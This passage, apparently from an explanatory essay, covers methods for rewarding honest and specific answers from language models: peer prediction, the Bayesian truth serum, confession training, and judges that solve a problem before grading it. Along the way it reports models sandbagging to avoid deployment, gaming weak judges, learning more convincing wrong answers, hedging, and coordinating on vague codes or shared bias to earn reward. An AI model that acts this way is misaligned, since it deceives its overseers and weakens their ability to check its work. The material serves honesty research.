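| Its conclusion, reversed at random one time in ten | 0.17 |
| Its conclusion half the time, at random, and "it depends" otherwise | 0.14 |
| Always "it depends" | 0 |

Blurring a report can't raise this score. A predictor that hears the sharp version could always ignore the extra detail, so the blurred version can never help it more. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

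$$I(f(A);B) \le I(A;B)$$

Here $f$ is any way of rewriting A's report, and $I$ is mutual information, which equals the average score. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) used this inequality to explain several earlier peer prediction schemes and design new ones. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) applies it to any reporting strategy, since every strategy is a way of processing what the party knows. As *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) explains, the inequality requires the rewriting to be independent of the other party's signal. If A could see B's report, A could earn more by copying it.

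The score also rewards codes. If A says "no" whenever it means yes, and the predictor accounts for this, A gets the same 0.28 bits. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a grader with no prior knowledge of how the parties' signals are related can't score honesty strictly higher than everyone swapping labels in this way. A model could even use vague sentences as its code, writing "local factors matter" for yes and "the relationship is complex" for no, which would give the predictor a lot of information while telling an ordinary reader almost nothing.

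### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's version, the grader has to know in advance how the parties' signals are related. Drazen Prelec removed that requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The score rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents predicted.

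Suppose 30 per cent of respondents say that the rise reduced employment, but everyone predicted that 20 per cent would. Each respondent who gave that answer gains $\log_2(0.30/0.20)$, or 0.58 bits. The other 70 per cent lose 0.19 bits each, because everyone predicted that they would make up 80 per cent. The minority therefore does better, even though the majority outnumbers it by more than two to one. A second part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions.

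This encourages honesty because holding a view is some evidence that others hold it too. Someone who thinks the rise led to job losses should expect that view to be a little more common than people on the other side predict. Prelec showed that, in a very large population with shared starting beliefs, nobody gains by misreporting when everyone else is honest.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum as a reward in GRPO. One model answered the same true/false question several times after the user had stated a view, and the method treated each answer as a separate respondent. With each answer, the model also predicted how many of the others would match it. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80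 to 93 per cent. Training on the correct answers instead did no better.

Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the signals in their theory represent what the model believes, not what is true. That suits an honesty reward, but their model had to answer true or false, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model can also answer "it depends".

Suppose GRPO uses this score as the reward, and seven of eight answers say "it depends" while one says the rise reduced employment. If all eight predicted that 99 per cent would say "it depends" and 1 per cent would make this claim, the committed answer scores $\log_2(0.125/0.01)$, or 3.6 bits, and each vague one loses 0.18 bits. The score could therefore train a model to be less vague, provided that it still commits occasionally. But it would give the same reward to the claim that the rise created jobs, if that claim were equally unexpected.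 And if all eight answers are vague and make the same prediction, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to free text. Several models answer the same question, and another language model, the "expert", acts as the predictor. To score one model's answer, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with answers from that model and from a second one. They then show it the new question and the first model's answer, and calculate how probable the expert finds the second model's exact answer. They repeat this without showing the first model's answer. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the score:

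$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

$A_s$ is the answer the researchers are scoring, and $A_t$ is the answer the expert has to predict. Each model takes both roles in turn. The researchers then train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

Their first theorem assumes that all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under that assumption, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward. The theorem covers vagueness as well as lies because it applies to any way of rewriting honest answers, including replacing them all with "it depends". The researchers therefore claim that the method penalises uninformative answers as well as deceptive ones.

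A second theorem lets the starting beliefs differ within limits, but requires many models and experts. Suppose the bounds on those differences and on how strongly one answer can predict another add up to 1, and the developer accepts a possible gain of 0.1 from dishonesty. For the result to hold with 95 per cent probability, the formula gives about 720 models and 720 experts when a question has four possible answers, and nearly 800,000 of each when an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters. Fewer might be enough, but the training experiment used four models and one expert, so the theorem does not support its results.

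In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs chosen by peer prediction. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. Peer prediction had little effect on models that hadn't first been trained to deceive.

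The method generally worked better with a weak expert. Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert correlated with correctness at 0.19, while those from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated at −0.16. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the second model's answer without help, so the first model's answer makes less difference. An honest answer outscored a deceptive one from the same model on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on which models the researchers combined.

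None of these experiments compares a committed answer with an honest but vague one, so the support for the claim about vagueness comes mainly from the theorem. Larger Llama models tended to score higher than smaller ones, which fits the claim about informativeness, but larger models also get more answers right. The researchers also had a model delete anything that looked like a caveat, so that deceptive answers would be harder to recognize. This removed much of the wording that a test of hedging would need.

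Free text also complicates the result that "it depends" earns zero. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) expects a low-effort review of a research paper to earn something, because features common to such papers help predict part of another review. A careful review should earn more, because only that kind of review can help predict comments about a particular proof. On the minimum wage question, an answer that gave the date of the rise and the old and new wages might predict much of another model's text without mentioning employment. Answers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so their conclusions may have contributed little to their scores.

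### When the parties are divided, biased or all vague

Peer prediction has one clear advantage on disputed questions because its stakes shrink as disagreement grows. With a fixed penalty of 3 and an acceptance rate of 55 per cent, the average score for claiming that the rise reduced employment was −0.80 points. Under peer prediction, if A and B agree only 55 per cent of the time and the predictor knows it, an honest yes or no still earns about 0.007 bits. That is more than "it depends" earns, but a small bonus for balanced-sounding prose would outweigh it.

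The parties could also all become vague. If B always answers "it depends", A has nothing to predict and earns zero whatever it answers. When both are vague, neither model can gain by committing to an answer alone. Both would earn more if they committed together, but training that improves one answer at a time may never lead them to do so. If B is vague at random 90 per cent of the time, A still earns 0.028 bits on average for honesty, a tenth of its usual reward. A developer could prevent the collapse by requiring some of the parties to give a definite answer, such as a probability for a fixed proposition.

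Shared bias is harder to fix. Suppose two models' readings of the evidence agree 60 per cent of the time, but their impressions of what most commentators think agree 90 per cent of the time. Each model earns 0.03 bits if both report their readings of the evidence, but 0.53 bits if both report their impressions of what most commentators think. Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this choice, because it treats a model's answer as its only private information. Models from different developers might share fewer biases, but they still learn from much of the same internet text.

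A model with better evidence than its peers can earn less reward by reporting what that evidence shows. Suppose model A has read a payroll study that model B hasn't, and concludes that the rise reduced employment. A estimates a 30 per cent chance that B will agree. The predictor has no information about the study and still uses an agreement rate of 80 per cent.

| A's report | Average score, by A's estimate (bits) |
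|---|---|
| "Yes" (honest) | −0.72 |
| "It depends" | 0 |
| "No" | 0.08 |

The honest answer beats the vague one only if A expects B to agree at least 66 per cent of the time. Below that, A is better off being vague or going along with B, much as it would be with an ordinary grader. The truth serum helps a minority that is larger than people expect, but not a lone dissenter. If one respondent in 100 holds a view and everyone predicted two, that respondent loses one bit.

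Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. They suspect this is because starting beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable to this.

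### Paying for an honest confession

Peer prediction tries to reward the answer itself for being informative. A developer could instead leave that reward alone and ask the model afterwards what was wrong with its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that does this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered, a system message asks it for a report that lists:

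- every instruction and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones
- whether the answer satisfied each one, with reasons
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores whether the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This reward applies only to the confession, so admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI added this step in 25 per cent of cases during training.

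On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

A confession can score well even with a weak judge. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to put the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence was that length. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same weak model also judged the confessions, but these became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that a confession is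 easy to check because it shows the judge where to look. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

OpenAI doesn't explain in either post how the reward model scores a confession that is unclear or only partly complete. This matters because a reward that gave half credit for "some constraints may not have been fully met" could teach the model the same hedging in confessions that developers want to remove from answers. A model could also confess several trivial faults and leave out a serious one. If the judge notices such an omission 1 per cent of the time but misunderstands an honest explanation 5 per cent of the time, and the penalties are equal, the model would get a higher average reward by leaving the fault out.

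Barak and colleagues do separate these cases when they evaluate finished confessions. In one category, the model admits that the bad behaviour broke an objective. In another, it mentions the behaviour elsewhere in the report, and in a third, it discusses the behaviour but claims to be unsure whether it happened. After training, the model was much more likely to admit a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure. This is encouraging evidence that training can make a model's reports about itself more definite.

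In one test, however, full confessions became less common after training. The test's scenarios gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, because a high score would stop its deployment. In most of the cases the researchers read, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say why. A grader that looked only for false statements would have found nothing wrong with those confessions.

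### Why a list of verdicts is harder to blur

Suppose a model gives the vague third answer about the minimum wage, and a grader asks it to review that answer in free prose. It could reply, "I tried to address the question while reflecting the complexity of the evidence." The grader would struggle to call this false. A list forces the model to be more definite:

- **Objective:** estimate whether the rise reduced employment.
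- **Verdict:** did not comply.
- **Reason:** the answer lists considerations but gives no estimate.

The grader can check this verdict by looking for an estimate in the answer, without knowing what happened to employment. If the model writes "fully complied", the grader can ask it to quote the estimate. If the model leaves the objective out, the grader can mark the list as incomplete. The grader can therefore partly check for evasion even when it can't check the disputed claim.

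The list is less useful for what the model privately concluded. If the model writes "I had no view", nothing in the text will contradict it. The argument that honesty is easiest is also weaker here, because a model can point to a miscounted sentence but can't easily prove that it withheld an estimate of 80 per cent.

Subjective instructions make vague reports possible again. If a user asks for a "balanced" or "nuanced" answer, a model can defend a report that it "fully complied" after almost any reply. Splitting "balanced" into "covers both sides" and "gives each side appropriate weight" helps with the first part, but competent judges may disagree about what weight is appropriate. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the model was genuinely confused, for instance by ambiguous instructions. Instructions about disputed questions are often ambiguous, and a model could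 claim the same confusion to hide something.

The format isn't enough by itself either. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested it on GPT-5.6 Sol without any confession training. The model read 100 invented work logs in which a database query had never returned its results, followed by a question that only those results could answer. Rocchia asked it to answer and to add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. For 70 of the 100 logs, the model wrote in the record that nothing was unresolved. The record mentioned the missing results only when the prose answer did too, so it revealed nothing new.

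In a test of one model on one task, adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt reduced the share of answers that ignored the missing results from 73 to 9 per cent. But 83 per cent of answers then hedged, giving a caveat while still using the old, incomplete data. Only 8 per cent flagged that the question couldn't yet be answered, and that figure is uncertain because a human check contradicted several of the judge's verdicts.

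When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had left data missing, it said yes for all 110 logs in that check. An open invitation to list problems had not worked. For disputed questions, the grader should therefore write some of the items itself, such as "Did you have an estimate that you left out?" Barak and colleagues note that this approach is limited because a model may answer developers' questions honestly without being honest about things they never thought to ask.

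### Making the grader answer first

Any of these methods can fail if the grader accepts wrong answers that sound plausible. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on school maths problems, using its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the model learned to make more convincing mistakes: the share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while only about 20 per cent were correct. Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers.

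Zhou then told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2 per cent, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. That test used only 128 problems, so 1.2 per cent is probably a single mistake. But a judge that solved the problems without seeing the model's answer did equally well on the full set of 1,319.

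The improvement has a simple explanation. If the judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake:

$$\text{false acceptance} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

The judge could solve 93 per cent of these problems, so the rate should have been at most 7 per cent if it had solved them independently. The rate was 71.9 per cent, so seeing the model's answer must have influenced the judge's solutions. When Zhou used the blind judge as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

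Having the judge answer first helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, it reduced the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

The limit has no meaning when there is no agreed answer, because nobody can say how often the judge is right. A grader that decided the rise didn't reduce employment, and then accepted only matching answers, would just be enforcing its own opinion.

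The grader could still use its own answer to judge whether a reply is specific enough. Before reading the model's answer, the grader might write, "I'd put the chance that total employment fell by more than 1 per cent at about 25 per cent." It could then check whether the model's answer implies any probability for the same proposition, without requiring the two numbers to match. A reply of 80 per cent would pass, and "the relationship is complex" would fail. Zhou leaves this kind of extension to open-ended answers for future work, so these experiments don't show that the check would keep working during training.

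A grader that has just made its own estimate might read that estimate into a vague answer, as graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study did when they credited claims that an answer never stated. A developer could reduce this risk by having one grader write the estimate and another, which hasn't seen it, identify the model's position. If the first grader can't produce an estimate after studying the same evidence, the developer has less reason to treat the model's lack of one as evasion.
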